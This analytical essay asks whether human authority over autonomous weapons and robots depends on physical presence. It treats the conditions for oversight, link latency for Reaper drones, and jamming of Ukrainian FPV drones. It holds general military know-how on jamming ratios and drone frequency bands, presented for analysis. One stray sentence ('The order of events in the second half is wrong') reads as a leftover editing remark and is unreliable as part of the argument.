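# Does Physical Presence Matter for Human Authority over Autonomous Systems?

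## What human authority requires, and the three places a human can stand

Human authority over an autonomous system is a person's power to decide what a machine may do, and to stop or redirect it while that still makes a difference. "Autonomous" here means only that the machine takes in information through sensors, processes it with software and acts on the result without further human intervention, a closed loop described in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Some missile batteries, drones and factory robots work this way for all or part of a task. The people responsible for them can be in very different places when the machines act.

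A worker teaching a new task to a factory robot may stand within reach of its arm, holding a control with a three-position switch. The arm moves only while the worker keeps the switch in the middle position. It stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder, because people may do either in an emergency. The manual *Operation of enabling switches* quotes this rule from the American robot safety standard ANSI/RIA R15.06. Nieberg reported in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* (2026) that crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, on missions overseas. In Ukraine, some drones complete an attack after Russian jamming (radio noise that blocks the operator's signal) has cut the link, according to an analyst of the 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). A human authorised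 all three machines to act, but only the worker and the Reaper crew can still reverse that decision, because the Ukrainian operator has lost the link.

The worker is a co-located operator, someone who controls or supervises a machine from beside it, on board it or within direct reach of its controls. The Reaper crew are remote operators, who work through a data link of any length. A soldier flying a small drone from a cellar two kilometres away is also a remote operator, like the crew in Nevada. Once the Ukrainian drone loses its link, it runs on pre-delegated authority, which is permission to act, with its limits, that a human gives before the machine meets the situation.

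Few systems stay in one arrangement from start to finish. Crews with a direct line of sight to the aircraft handled takeoff and landing for Reapers over Afghanistan, and crews in the United States or elsewhere flew them in between. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) now describes a US-based crew that runs the entire mission over long-range links. Ukrainian crews still divide the work for the Zozulia, a petrol-engined strike drone. A team assembles and launches it in the field, and operators in a control room that may be anywhere in the country fly it over satellite internet, as Farrell described in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026). Other Ukrainian drones change arrangement near the target. Pilots fly them by hand, and neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch, Valle wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner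 i Ukraina* (2026).

The military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko expects humans to keep control during the earlier part of such flights. He explained in InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that a drone that had to cover 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Human control also changes during a factory robot's work. A programmer teaches the arm its movements from close by, then leaves the enclosure, and the arm repeats them on permission given earlier in the day. Whether a machine is "remotely controlled" therefore depends on which moment of its work is meant.

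### The four conditions

Wherever a person stands, they have authority over a machine's decision only if all four conditions hold: the relevant information reaches them, they have the time and competence to judge it, their command can reach the machine, and the machine obeys.

The ICRC asks nearly the same of anyone who supervises an autonomous system: situational awareness (perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next), enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, which may be a communication link or physical controls. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility and reaches similar requirements. It requires an overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control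 and fitting intentions. Self-control includes attention. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles through an uneventful shift will lose concentration, and more information on the screen can't make up for that. Intentions affect whether oversight does any good, but a person with bad intentions can still have complete authority over a machine.

Both lists treat the means of intervention as a single item. Splitting it is useful because a command can fail on the way or on arrival, and the remedies differ. Jamming stops a command from reaching a machine that would have obeyed it. A stop button with a broken circuit fails even when the human is there to press it. Sterz and colleagues call the broken button a "pseudo-option" because the person only seems to have influence.

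The four conditions also have to hold repeatedly. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and stress that sensing includes measuring the effect of the last intervention. An operator who sends an abort command but cannot see whether the machine aborted cannot complete the loop.

Proposed standards differ on how much the person needs to know. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), asks for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when an operator starts an attack. Sterz and colleagues allow the person to be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as they know enough to avert the risk. The ICRAC standard seems too strict to be much use for comparing arrangements, since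 even a soldier with a rifle would often fail to meet it. The weaker standard requires an awkward judgement about how much knowledge is enough, but we can at least use it to distinguish a good camera feed from a bad one.

### The time test

Time is the condition that people can most easily put into numbers. A human veto is real only if

*D* + *H* + *C* + *M* < *W*

where *D* is the delay before an event at the machine appears to the human, *H* is the time the human needs to decide and give the command, *C* is the delay before that command reaches the machine, and *M* is the time the machine needs to carry it out. *W* is the window, measured from the event to the moment when the act becomes irreversible. *D* and *C* together make up the round-trip latency.

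Placing the operator beside the machine nearly eliminates the link delay but does not shorten the time the human needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the link takes half a second each way, the human needs three seconds, and the machine needs one second to break off, for a total of five seconds. With a window of four and a half seconds, a remote operator is too late. Beside the machine, *D* and *C* shrink to almost nothing and the total drops to about four seconds, so the same person is just quick enough. With a window of three and a half seconds, the person is too late in both places. The ICRC gives the everyday example of a person in a self-driving car who has the brake pedal underfoot but no time to take over before the collision.

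Control is nominal when it exists on paper but this inequality fails, so the human could not change the outcome. The formula also covers failures that do not look like problems of speed. A severed link makes *C* infinite, and a broken stop button does the same to *M*. If the operator never learns the fact the decision depends on, *H* is also infinite, because no amount of thinking will produce a sound judgement without it.

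Much depends on measuring *H* as the time a competent person needs to reach a judgement, which can be far longer than the time it takes to press a button. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for UN arms talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from the premise that a human who presses "fire" when a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on Human Rights Watch among others, gives a wartime example. Officers approved the outputs of an AI-assisted targeting system in as little as twenty seconds, using the time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, and did not examine how the system had classified the person. Whether they had more time matters for blame, but either way they did not judge the evidence.

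A weighted score can hide a failure of this kind. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) rates state cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on understanding, prediction, override, time and audit, then adds up the weighted results. The time score depends on the interval between an action becoming observable to the deploying state and becoming irreversible, which is the window *W* minus the delay *D*. Time has a weight of only 0.10, so a weapon that scored zero for time and 1 on everything else would total 0.90. That is above 0.875, the pass mark the paper calculates under one set of assumptions. Nayak and colleagues recognise the general problem and require a check of each dimension alongside the total. For a veto, the separate check is the one that matters, because a high audit score cannot make up for having too little time to stop an attack.

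Pre-delegated authority fails the time test by design for anything new that happens once the human is out of contact. It still gives the human some control, because a commander can restrict the type of target, the area and the duration before launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) counts such restrictions among the main measures of human control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that they can matter more than a last-minute intervention by an operator whose own role may be "more symbolic than substantive". This argument is persuasive only where the human could foresee what the machine would meet. The ICRC gives the example of a landmine, which can be perfectly dependable in that a certain weight always sets it off, even though the person who laid it does not know who will step on it.

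### Three distances

"Presence" can mean being close to the machine, to the people or objects it affects, or to the evidence needed for the decision, and these three distances can vary separately. All three are close to zero for the worker with the hand-held control, who is an arm's length from the robot, is the person most likely to get hurt, and can plainly see the evidence. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes in its technical manual that a programmer may be inside the robot's restricted space while teaching it, and that activating the wrong function there can cause an injury.

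With weapons, these distances can differ widely. The crew of a Patriot battery, the US Army air-defence system that Hawley described in *Patriot Wars* (2017), may sit beside its launcher but many kilometres from its target. The crew is also far from the evidence it needs for a decision. Its knowledge of an aircraft comes largely from a track on a display, which the radar and its software have already classified, and from other units' reports, so walking over to the launcher would not give it any more evidence.

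The Reaper crew in Nevada is much further from both the aircraft and the target, but it may be better informed. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who commanded Reaper units, told Nieberg that crews on the ground have "unlimited bandwidth" for intelligence feeds. That description is generous, and Cantwell has a stake in the aircraft. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) cautions that a remote operator's senses connect to the machine only through an interface. The crew therefore misses whatever the cameras miss. But the Patriot crew also depends on an interface, so this limitation is not unique to remote operators.

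Time can also separate people from the evidence. A team that launches a drone to find a target on its own stands beside the machine when it gives permission, but the facts that the decision to attack should depend on, such as who is near the target when the drone arrives, do not exist yet. In his preface to the study by Boulanin and colleagues, Dan Smith, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described the general worry that autonomy creates more "distance in time, space and understanding" between human decisions to use force and their consequences.

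### In, on and out of the loop

What the machine does when the human does nothing is a separate question from where the human is, and it is usually described by saying that the human is in, on or out of the loop. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, defines a human in the loop as someone who keeps selected key functions and makes all or most of the decisions. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, for example, the system will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. A human on the loop sets goals, watches and intervenes when necessary, as in Patriot's automatic mode, where the system fires unless an operator halts it. A human out of the loop can neither guide nor intervene, like someone who has launched a drone that loses its link and carries on with the attack.

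Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) set out a finer scale for weapons, with five levels. At the first, a human selects the target and initiates the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets for a human to choose from, and at the third it selects one and waits for approval. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can abort, and at the fifth it acts without that supervision. The biggest difference is between approval and supervision, because inaction has opposite effects. If an operator hesitates or the link drops, a weapon that waits for approval holds its fire and the target is missed, while a supervised weapon attacks anyway. The time test therefore matters most for humans on the loop, who must act to prevent an attack. It still applies to the others, since a Patriot operator who has approved a launch can abort the missile in flight, but only for a limited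 time.

In supervisory control, also called the on-the-loop arrangement, the machine runs the task while a human sets goals, watches and intervenes. The ICRC notes that engineers choose it in civilian settings for machines in outer space or deep under the sea, where communication delays rule out steering by hand. One machine can also combine arrangements. The crew of an armed drone, for example, makes the targeting decisions but only supervises the software that handles the flight. A human's position in the loop does not determine their physical location. The crew of an air-defence system in automatic mode is on the loop and co-located with the weapon, which fires on pre-delegated authority.

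Supervision is easiest when the machine has a safe state, a condition it can enter without instructions and in which it does no harm. For many factory robots that means standing still, so the three-position switch stops the robot whenever there is no deliberate command. The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems. Nayak and colleagues quote its requirement that a human overseer be able to interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". Some machines cannot easily reach such a state. A self-driving car that halts at once on a busy highway may cause the crash it was trying to avoid, and an aircraft, as the ICRC points out, cannot stop in mid-air. If its operator stops sending commands, the aircraft has to keep doing something that somebody chose beforehand. Even a drone under the closest remote control therefore has some authority delegated to it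 in advance.

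## How signal delay limits a remote operator

When a Reaper pilot in Nevada pulls back on the stick, the nose on the screen does not rise until the command has reached the aircraft and video of the result has come back. All remote operators face some delay. Over a satellite link, it can last more than a second, and for over two decades the US Air Force sent crews overseas so that nobody had to take off or land with that delay.

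### Where the delay arises

At 30 frames a second, the aircraft's camera takes about 33 milliseconds to capture each video frame. An onboard computer compresses the frame, and a transmitter sends it bit by bit to a satellite. The satellite relays it to a ground antenna, cables carry it to the control station, and another computer decompresses it for display. The pilot's command travels the same route in reverse, and the engine and control surfaces then take time to respond. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) describes a route that a consultant devised in 2001 for the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. The signal went from the aircraft over Afghanistan to a satellite, across to a second antenna on that satellite, down to a ground antenna in Europe, and through fibre-optic cable to the United States.

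Distance accounts for only part of the delay in a drone's control link. A geostationary satellite stays 35,786 kilometres above one point on the equator, so a signal travelling at the speed of light needs at least 240 milliseconds to go up and down. An Atlantic cable adds roughly 30 milliseconds. *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay*, by Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, quotes estimates from RTCA, a US aviation standards body, that a control link can achieve a one-way delay of 720 milliseconds by geostationary satellite and 226 by terrestrial link. Predator crews switched from line-of-sight radio to satellite at about 240 kilometres, a distance a radio signal covers in less than a millisecond. Almost all of the terrestrial delay and about two-thirds of the satellite delay must therefore come from equipment and ground networks.

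On a slow link, larger messages also add to the delay. Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025), in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, calculate that a 448-bit set of control inputs takes 187 milliseconds to send over an old aviation data link running at 2,400 bits per second. At 9.2 million bits per second, the top rate of a newer airport system, it takes about 0.05 milliseconds. Video requires far more data than control inputs and competes with them for capacity.

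RTCA's figures estimate what is technically achievable, and real links can be slower. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for flights beyond line of sight, taken from a 2005 Dutch report. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, a Predator squadron commander blamed a "six-second satellite delay" for the need to keep pilots near the runway. His figure is far higher than any other, and he may have included delays from outside the link.

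Satellites in low orbit would remove most of the signal's travel time. At a height of 550 kilometres, the trip up and down takes about 4 milliseconds when the satellite is overhead. The U.S. Air Force is working on controlling Reapers through such satellites. But if the other delays stayed as long as in RTCA's geostationary estimate, the one-way delay would fall only from 720 to about 485 milliseconds. Reducing it further would require faster equipment and shorter ground routes.

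### Why delay makes manual control unstable

A pilot flying by hand makes a constant stream of small corrections, and each depends on seeing what the last one did. Delay puts the corrections out of step with the aircraft. Engineers measure this as phase lag, in degrees of a full cycle:

phase lag = 360 × *f* × *τ*

where *f* is the number of times per second that the aircraft swings from one side to the other and back, and *τ* is the round-trip latency in seconds. At 0.5 cycles per second a full swing takes two seconds, so a delay of half a second is a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Suppose the left wing is at its lowest point. The pilot sees this and rolls right, but by the time the command takes effect the wings are already passing through level on their way to the right. A command meant to level the aircraft tips it over to the other side. The pilot then sees a low right wing and makes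 the same mistake in reverse.

A simple model shows how much gentler the pilot has to be. If the pilot commands a rate of roll proportional to the bank angle on the screen, the bank angle *x* follows

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*)

where *k* is the strength of the correction. The swings grow instead of dying out once *k* × *τ* exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, *k* can go as high as 6.3 per second. With 1.44 seconds, twice RTCA's one-way satellite figure, the limit is about 1.1. Real pilots anticipate and real aircraft add lags of their own, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, they suggest that a pilot on a geostationary link must correct nearly six times more gently, which is fine until a gust near the runway calls for a quick response.

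When an aircraft is slow to respond, operators instinctively add more input. US Navy engineers added delays to simulated landings of the Predator drone and the smaller Pioneer to find how much delay made operators lose control. Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing* quotes one operator: "I make my input but it doesn't respond, so I input more." Then all his inputs took effect together and he overcorrected in the opposite direction. By his account, the operators crashed hundreds of times. By comparison, an F/A-18 fighter pilot perceives the result of a stick movement in less than a tenth of a second.

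People do not always recognise signal delay. Hayashi and colleagues recount a 1960s experiment in which Bell Telephone Laboratories added delay to its own staff's calls. Most of the staff did not notice the delay, and when a call seemed poor, they tended to blame the other speaker for being slow or inattentive.

The safer habit is move-and-wait, in which the operator makes a small movement, then stops to see the result before making another. This keeps a slow ground robot under control but takes considerable time. Ten corrections over a 1.44-second round trip involve more than 14 seconds of waiting. Pang and colleagues point out that aircraft cannot use this method because they cannot stop in mid-air.

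### What the experiments found

Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, ran the most demanding test of human pilots. His 29 participants were fighter pilots who had flown recently and were qualified to lead a four-aircraft formation. Each flew twelve simulated dogfights in virtual reality against a computer opponent at its "expert" setting, for a total of 348 engagements. The simulator added a round-trip delay of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 seconds in a balanced order, and pilots were not told which delay they had. Each pilot flew twice at each delay, once starting head-on at 450 knots and once starting side by side at 250 knots.

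The score measured position near the end of the fight. An aircraft directly behind its opponent and pointing at it scored 1, and one directly in front of its opponent scored −1. In Thirtyacre (2021), *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*, the dissertation behind the later article, the average high-speed score falls from 0.539 without delay to 0.133 with a delay of 1.25 seconds, and the average low-speed score falls from 0.659 to 0.189.

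Scores fell unevenly as delay increased. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference in either kind of fight, and pilots often failed to notice it. In high-speed fights, scores then levelled off, with no significant difference between 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 seconds. About half of the high-speed loss came between 1.0 and 1.25 seconds. Low-speed fights had no such plateau. Thirtyacre suggests that a pilot in a fast fight can hold one long, steady turn, and that delay is perceptible only when the pilot changes something. This fits the phase-lag formula, in which delay affects slow changes less than quick ones.

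He also noticed that the pilots became stuck between orienting, deciding and acting, and only occasionally went back to observing the opponent. He compares this to a moving version of move-and-wait. This pattern may matter as much for human authority as the lost points do, because a pilot who is busy controlling the aircraft has less attention left for judging what it should do.

The delayed pilots' scores are inflated because Thirtyacre gave them a better aircraft than the opponent's. They reached 11 g, while the opponent peaked at 7.3. Between equal aircraft and pilots, he expects a loss of 0.406 to put the delayed pilot in a position that would probably end in defeat. Skill also made a large difference. One pilot averaged 0.668 with the longest delay, better than the group did with no delay. But skill could only compensate for so much. When Thirtyacre tried delays of 1.5 seconds or more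 before the main experiment, pilots often flew into the ground. Twice RTCA's satellite estimate is just under 1.5 seconds.

Landing is a far more common task for drones than dogfighting. In *Effect of Control Latency on Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Zingale and Taylor (2015) tested take-offs and landings for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Eleven drone pilots flew simulated aircraft with little automation, half the time in crosswinds, at delays of 180, 494, 750 and 1,026 milliseconds from input to visible response. As the delay grew, the pilots strayed more from the flight pattern and rated the aircraft as harder to handle. Performance was worse than at the baseline when delays exceeded 494 milliseconds. The sample was small, and the four delays were too widely spaced to locate a threshold precisely, but the result roughly agrees with Thirtyacre's. A round trip of a quarter of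 a second does little harm, half a second is borderline, and the delay over a geostationary link is well beyond both.

Pang and colleagues ran more than a million simulations for each of two routes, with an autopilot rather than a human pilot steering an F-16 between waypoints over a link that was sometimes slow and sometimes absent. Missions failed more often as the one-way delay rose, even though it never exceeded 0.1 seconds. Such short delays probably caused failures because they affected the fast, continuous control signals that a real aircraft would normally handle on board. On the harder route, with an otherwise perfect connection, the aircraft reached its last waypoint at one-way delays of 0.062 and 0.064 seconds but circled it indefinitely at 0.063, an effect the paper calls latency blockage. The effect seems specific to that route and controller, but it shows that testing a few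 delays is not enough to assume that those in between are safe.

From this work Pang and colleagues propose a single measure of link quality, communicability:

*P*<sub>comm</sub> = *P*<sub>A</sub> · e<sup>−(1 − *P*<sub>A</sub>)(*τ*<sub>msg</sub> + *ε*)</sup>

Here *P*<sub>A</sub> is the share of time that the link is up, *τ*<sub>msg</sub> is the duration of a message in seconds, and *ε* is the one-way delay. Communicability estimates the chance that the link will carry a message sent at a random moment. It has a serious weakness as a guide to human control, because delay hardly affects it. With a link that is up 95 percent of the time and a 187-millisecond message, raising the delay from 0.05 to 0.72 seconds lowers communicability only from about 0.94 to 0.91. If the link never drops, the value is 1 at any delay, even one that makes the aircraft impossible to fly. A designer would still have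 to compare the delay with the time the task allows.

### The time test for a landing and a missile

To apply the time test, suppose an aircraft approaches a runway at 80 knots (about 41 metres per second), the Predator's cruising speed. On a normal three-degree slope, it sinks at 2.2 metres per second. If a gust doubles the sink rate ten metres above the ground, the aircraft will hit the runway in 2.3 seconds unless the pilot corrects it. Assume that an alert pilot reacts in half a second and that the aircraft needs 0.8 seconds to stop sinking.

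In the missile example, someone walks into view 12 seconds before impact. The crew needs three seconds to understand what it sees and decide to abort, and the missile needs four seconds to turn far enough away. Both examples use RTCA's link estimates, and the other times are assumptions for illustration.

| Case | Window | Link, both ways | Human | Machine | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
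| Gust on landing, terrestrial link | 2.3 s | 0.45 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 1.75 s | Yes |
| Gust on landing, geostationary link | 2.3 s | 1.44 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 2.74 s | No |
| Missile abort, terrestrial link | 12 s | 0.45 s | 3 s | 4 s | 7.45 s | Yes |
| Missile abort, geostationary link | 12 s | 1.44 s | 3 s | 4 s | 8.44 s | Yes |

The extra second of satellite delay determines the outcome of the landing but not of this abort. It would change the outcome for the missile only if the person appeared between about 7.5 and 8.4 seconds before impact. Both crews could stop the missile if the person appeared earlier, and neither could if the person appeared later. A landing also takes many corrections in a row, so a pilot who makes one late starts the next from a worse position.

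An accident in February 2024 shows how much delay the human operator can add. A Reaper took off in Africa under automatic control, with the throttle lever left at idle, contrary to the checklist. The pilot switched the automation off 21 seconds after take-off, and the thrust fell. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, investigators found in a simulator that adding power within 18 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft. The pilot began to add power after 22 seconds, when the Reaper was about to hit the ground. By then the sensor operator had mistaken the problem for a mechanical failure, and the pilot had made an emergency radio call.

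Even a geostationary round trip would have taken only about 1.4 of those 18 seconds. The crew had a working link and enough time to act, but did not understand what was wrong soon enough. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* identifies them as a launch-and-recovery crew, the kind the Air Force had sent overseas because of the satellite delay.

### How the forward crew became unnecessary

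The practice began with the search for Osama bin Laden. In September 2000 one American team launched and landed unarmed Predators in Uzbekistan, while another flew them over Afghanistan from a third country more than 3,000 miles away. Whittle writes that the consultant who had worked out the communications called this "split operations". The Air Force then moved the distant crew to the United States and routed its signals through Europe. On 7 October 2001 a crew in the car park of the CIA's headquarters in Virginia fired the first missile a Predator ever launched at an enemy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War From Afar* reports that the head of Air Combat Command approved "remote split operations" for Predator units generally in May 2002.

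Reaper operations kept this division between forward and distant crews. AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East, said crews launched and landed aircraft overseas because of satellite delay, and one of its Predator pilots called the delay "not optimal" for taking off and recovering aircraft. Cantwell, the former Reaper commander, told Nieberg that the forward crews would travel around the world just to take off and land.

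Automation removed the need for local take-off and landing crews in stages. Unmanned Systems Technology (2018) reported the first automatic landing of an Air Force Reaper, followed by the first automatic take-off. At first the system worked only at prepared airfields, because a Reaper had to taxi along the runway while its crew marked reference points. In July 2021 a test crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada avoided this step. Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* describes how the crew flew a Reaper by satellite to a base in New Mexico, landed, taxied and took off again, using reference points taken from imagery. The next day the crew did the same at another base, using the aircraft's targeting camera to survey the runway.

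By 2023 the Air Force was training students to take off and land by satellite. A deployment that once needed about 55 maintainers could manage with ten, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The squadron that taught manual take-off and landing flew its last line-of-sight sorties on 22 May 2025, when crews made their final manual landings. On 13 October it entered combat for the first time, flying every phase by satellite, as O'Shea reported in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*.

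Automation mostly replaced presence for the fast task, but this does not show that human authority moved to slower decisions. The forward crew were also remote operators, since they sat in a control station and worked through a radio link, and the software replaced that short link. Maintainers still work beside the aircraft. Munguia explains in *SLR* that they start it with a portable control station and then transfer control to the distant crew.

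The order of events in the second half is wrong. Crews in the United States were already watching targets and firing missiles in 2001, some 17 years before the first automatic landing of an Air Force Reaper. Authority over the landing passed from a pilot flying by hand to a crew supervising software, but authority over the slower decisions did not have to move.

Munguia writes that these crews "can intervene immediately" if something unsafe happens. Over a geostationary link, the signal's round trip adds more than a second to the time the crew needs to notice a problem and decide what to do. The crew can still call off a landing while the aircraft is well above the runway, but cannot respond in time to a gust at ten metres. The arrangement may well be safer than a tired pilot landing by hand, but during those last seconds the crew's control is nominal and the software acts alone, on authority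 delegated to it in advance.

Supervisory commands can still cause accidents, even though they leave more time. The RQ-4, a large surveillance drone, flies under this kind of supervision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* describes one that broke off its approach automatically and began a preprogrammed go-around. A pilot and an instructor took over and overrode its altitude when they should have given it a new route. The drone obeyed the command and stayed on the go-around, 4,000 feet higher than planned, and neither of them realised. It could not descend fast enough, overshot the base and crashed.

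### Where delay hardly matters

Most of a Reaper's work is much less urgent. It can watch an area for up to 24 hours, and a picture that arrives a second late is almost as useful as a live one for learning who comes and goes at a house. Delay becomes a problem again when the crew has to follow a moving target by hand. If the picture arrives 0.72 seconds late, the operator sees a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour ten metres behind its true position, and the command to move the camera takes further time to reach the aircraft.

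Remote operators can tolerate more delay in conversation than in flight control. Hayashi and colleagues had eight retired air traffic controllers and eight remote pilots handle a simulated drone flight near San Francisco, with one-way voice delays of 400, 900 and 2,000 milliseconds, all above the FAA's limit of 390. At 2,000 milliseconds people talked over each other more often, but the controllers' workload worsened only when traffic was also heavy. The experiment delayed voices but not flight commands, so it does not show that a drone can fly safely with a two-second lag. A slower voice link may be acceptable because pilots already take an average of 3.3 seconds to begin answering a controller's turn instruction, and the next instruction is rarely so urgent that tenths of a second matter. In simulations of merging arrivals that Pang and colleagues cite, the risk of aircraft coming too close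 rose only when the response took longer than 30 seconds or more than a fifth of the messages went missing.

For the largest decisions, the delay may come entirely from outside the communication link. On 28 September 2000, a Predator over Afghanistan filmed a man whom intelligence analysts took to be bin Laden. Viewers received the video by satellite, but no submarine was in position to launch a cruise missile.

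## How jamming cuts the operator off, and how the link is kept

Jamming can stop a command from reaching the machine at all, rather than just delaying it. The jammer's signal only has to be strong enough at the receiving antenna to drown out the operator's, so the jammer does not need to break a code or take over the drone.

### Three signals a drone can lose

Most remotely operated drones depend on a command link from the operator, a video link back, and navigation signals from satellites such as GPS. A jammer can affect only receivers, as the electronic warfare textbook *EW 102* points out, so its signal has to reach the drone to block commands or navigation, and the ground station, which may be many kilometres away, to block the video.

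An operator who loses only the command link can still see someone walk into view but cannot call off the attack, because *C* in the time test has become infinite. If the video fails instead, the drone would still respond to commands, but the operator has nothing on which to base a decision, so *D* is infinite. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen reports that an engineer at a Ukrainian drone workshop told him in January 2026 that Russian jamming is mainly intended to blind the pilot by filling the video feed with "snow".

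A drone that loses satellite navigation may be unable to determine its position, even if its link to the operator still works. This matters little for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a target. Many carry no satellite receiver, and their pilots steer by landmarks. But a long-range drone following preset coordinates can carry out its orders exactly and still arrive in the wrong place. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, mention a Ukrainian sea drone that exploded in a Romanian port after electronic warfare sent it off course, but they do not specify which of its signals failed.

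Protecting the video from jamming can increase the delay. Digital video resists jamming better than analogue but takes longer to process, and Schwennesen writes that the difference between 20 and 100 milliseconds can decide whether a front-line attack succeeds. Although Thirtyacre's fighter pilots barely noticed a delay of 250 milliseconds, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour travels 1.3 metres in the extra 80 milliseconds, which is enough to miss a doorway. Most front-line FPV units have therefore kept analogue video.

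### Why a closer transmitter helps

The contest between operator and jammer depends on the strength of each signal when it reaches the drone. In open space, with similar antennas and both signals on the same channel, the ratio is

*J*/*S* = (*P*<sub>J</sub> / *P*<sub>O</sub>) × (*d*<sub>O</sub> / *d*<sub>J</sub>)²

where *P*<sub>J</sub> and *P*<sub>O</sub> are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and *d*<sub>J</sub> and *d*<sub>O</sub> are their distances from the drone. The distances are squared because a signal spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance. Engineers usually give the result in decibels (dB), ten times the logarithm of the ratio, so every 10 dB means a tenfold difference. At 0 dB the two signals are equally strong. Below that, jamming usually fails, according to Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*.

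Suppose that the operator transmits at 1 watt and the jammer at 10 watts.

| Operator to drone | Jammer to drone | Jammer's signal is stronger by | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 km | 1,000 times | 30 dB |
| 2 km | 1 km | 40 times | 16 dB |
| 10 km | 100 m | 100,000 times | 50 dB |
| 2 km | 100 m | 4,000 times | 36 dB |

Moving from 10 kilometres to 2 makes the operator's signal 25 times stronger at the drone, a gain of 14 dB. In this physical sense, being closer gives the operator more authority, though possibly not enough. With the jammer one kilometre from the drone, the operator would have to come within about 320 metres of the drone to match the jammer's signal. If the jammer were seven kilometres away, the operator would have the stronger signal from 2 kilometres but not from 10.

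In the last two rows, the jammer is beside the target. The drone flies towards it, so the link gets worse throughout the approach and is weakest just before impact, when the operator has the clearest view of the target and the last chance to break off.

Distance matters even more near the ground. Warrington uses a formula in which signals weaken with the fourth power of distance, because the wave reflected from the ground partly cancels the direct one. In his example, a jammer four kilometres from a receiver overpowers a radio three kilometres away by about 3 dB. To match the jammer, the radio has to move to within 2.5 kilometres of the receiver, or within 1.9 if the jammer comes a kilometre closer. Under this formula, moving from 10 kilometres to 2 strengthens the received signal by 28 dB.

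A drone flying high avoids most of this loss until it dives. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how drones lost their radio connection near the ground because hills, buildings and other obstacles blocked the signal. Pilots on Jajcay's team sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and relied on inertia to carry it there after they had lost control, so their authority could end before impact even without jamming.

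Operators can also make a jammer spread its power. If their radio hops unpredictably among 40 channels and the jammer has to cover all of them, each channel receives a fortieth of the jamming power, a reduction of 16 dB. In the example above, this makes the signal from the operator at 2 kilometres as strong as the jamming, while the signal from 10 kilometres is still 14 dB weaker. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, reports that FPV drones mostly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands in 2023. By 2025 they were using frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front.

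Moving closer to the drone helps the video link much less than the command link. The video receiver is at the ground station, so an operator who approaches the drone usually approaches the jammer too. With a jammer one kilometre beyond the drone, moving from 10 kilometres to 2 in open space improves the signal-to-jamming ratio by less than 3 dB for video, compared with 14 dB for commands. The operator may therefore regain the ability to steer the drone but still have no video.

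### How often jamming succeeds in Ukraine

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics while serving on a Ukrainian FPV drone team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. The team's drones hit their target on 43 percent of sorties, and enemy jamming brought them down on 31 percent. About 3 percent more failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3 percent because of interference from another drone.

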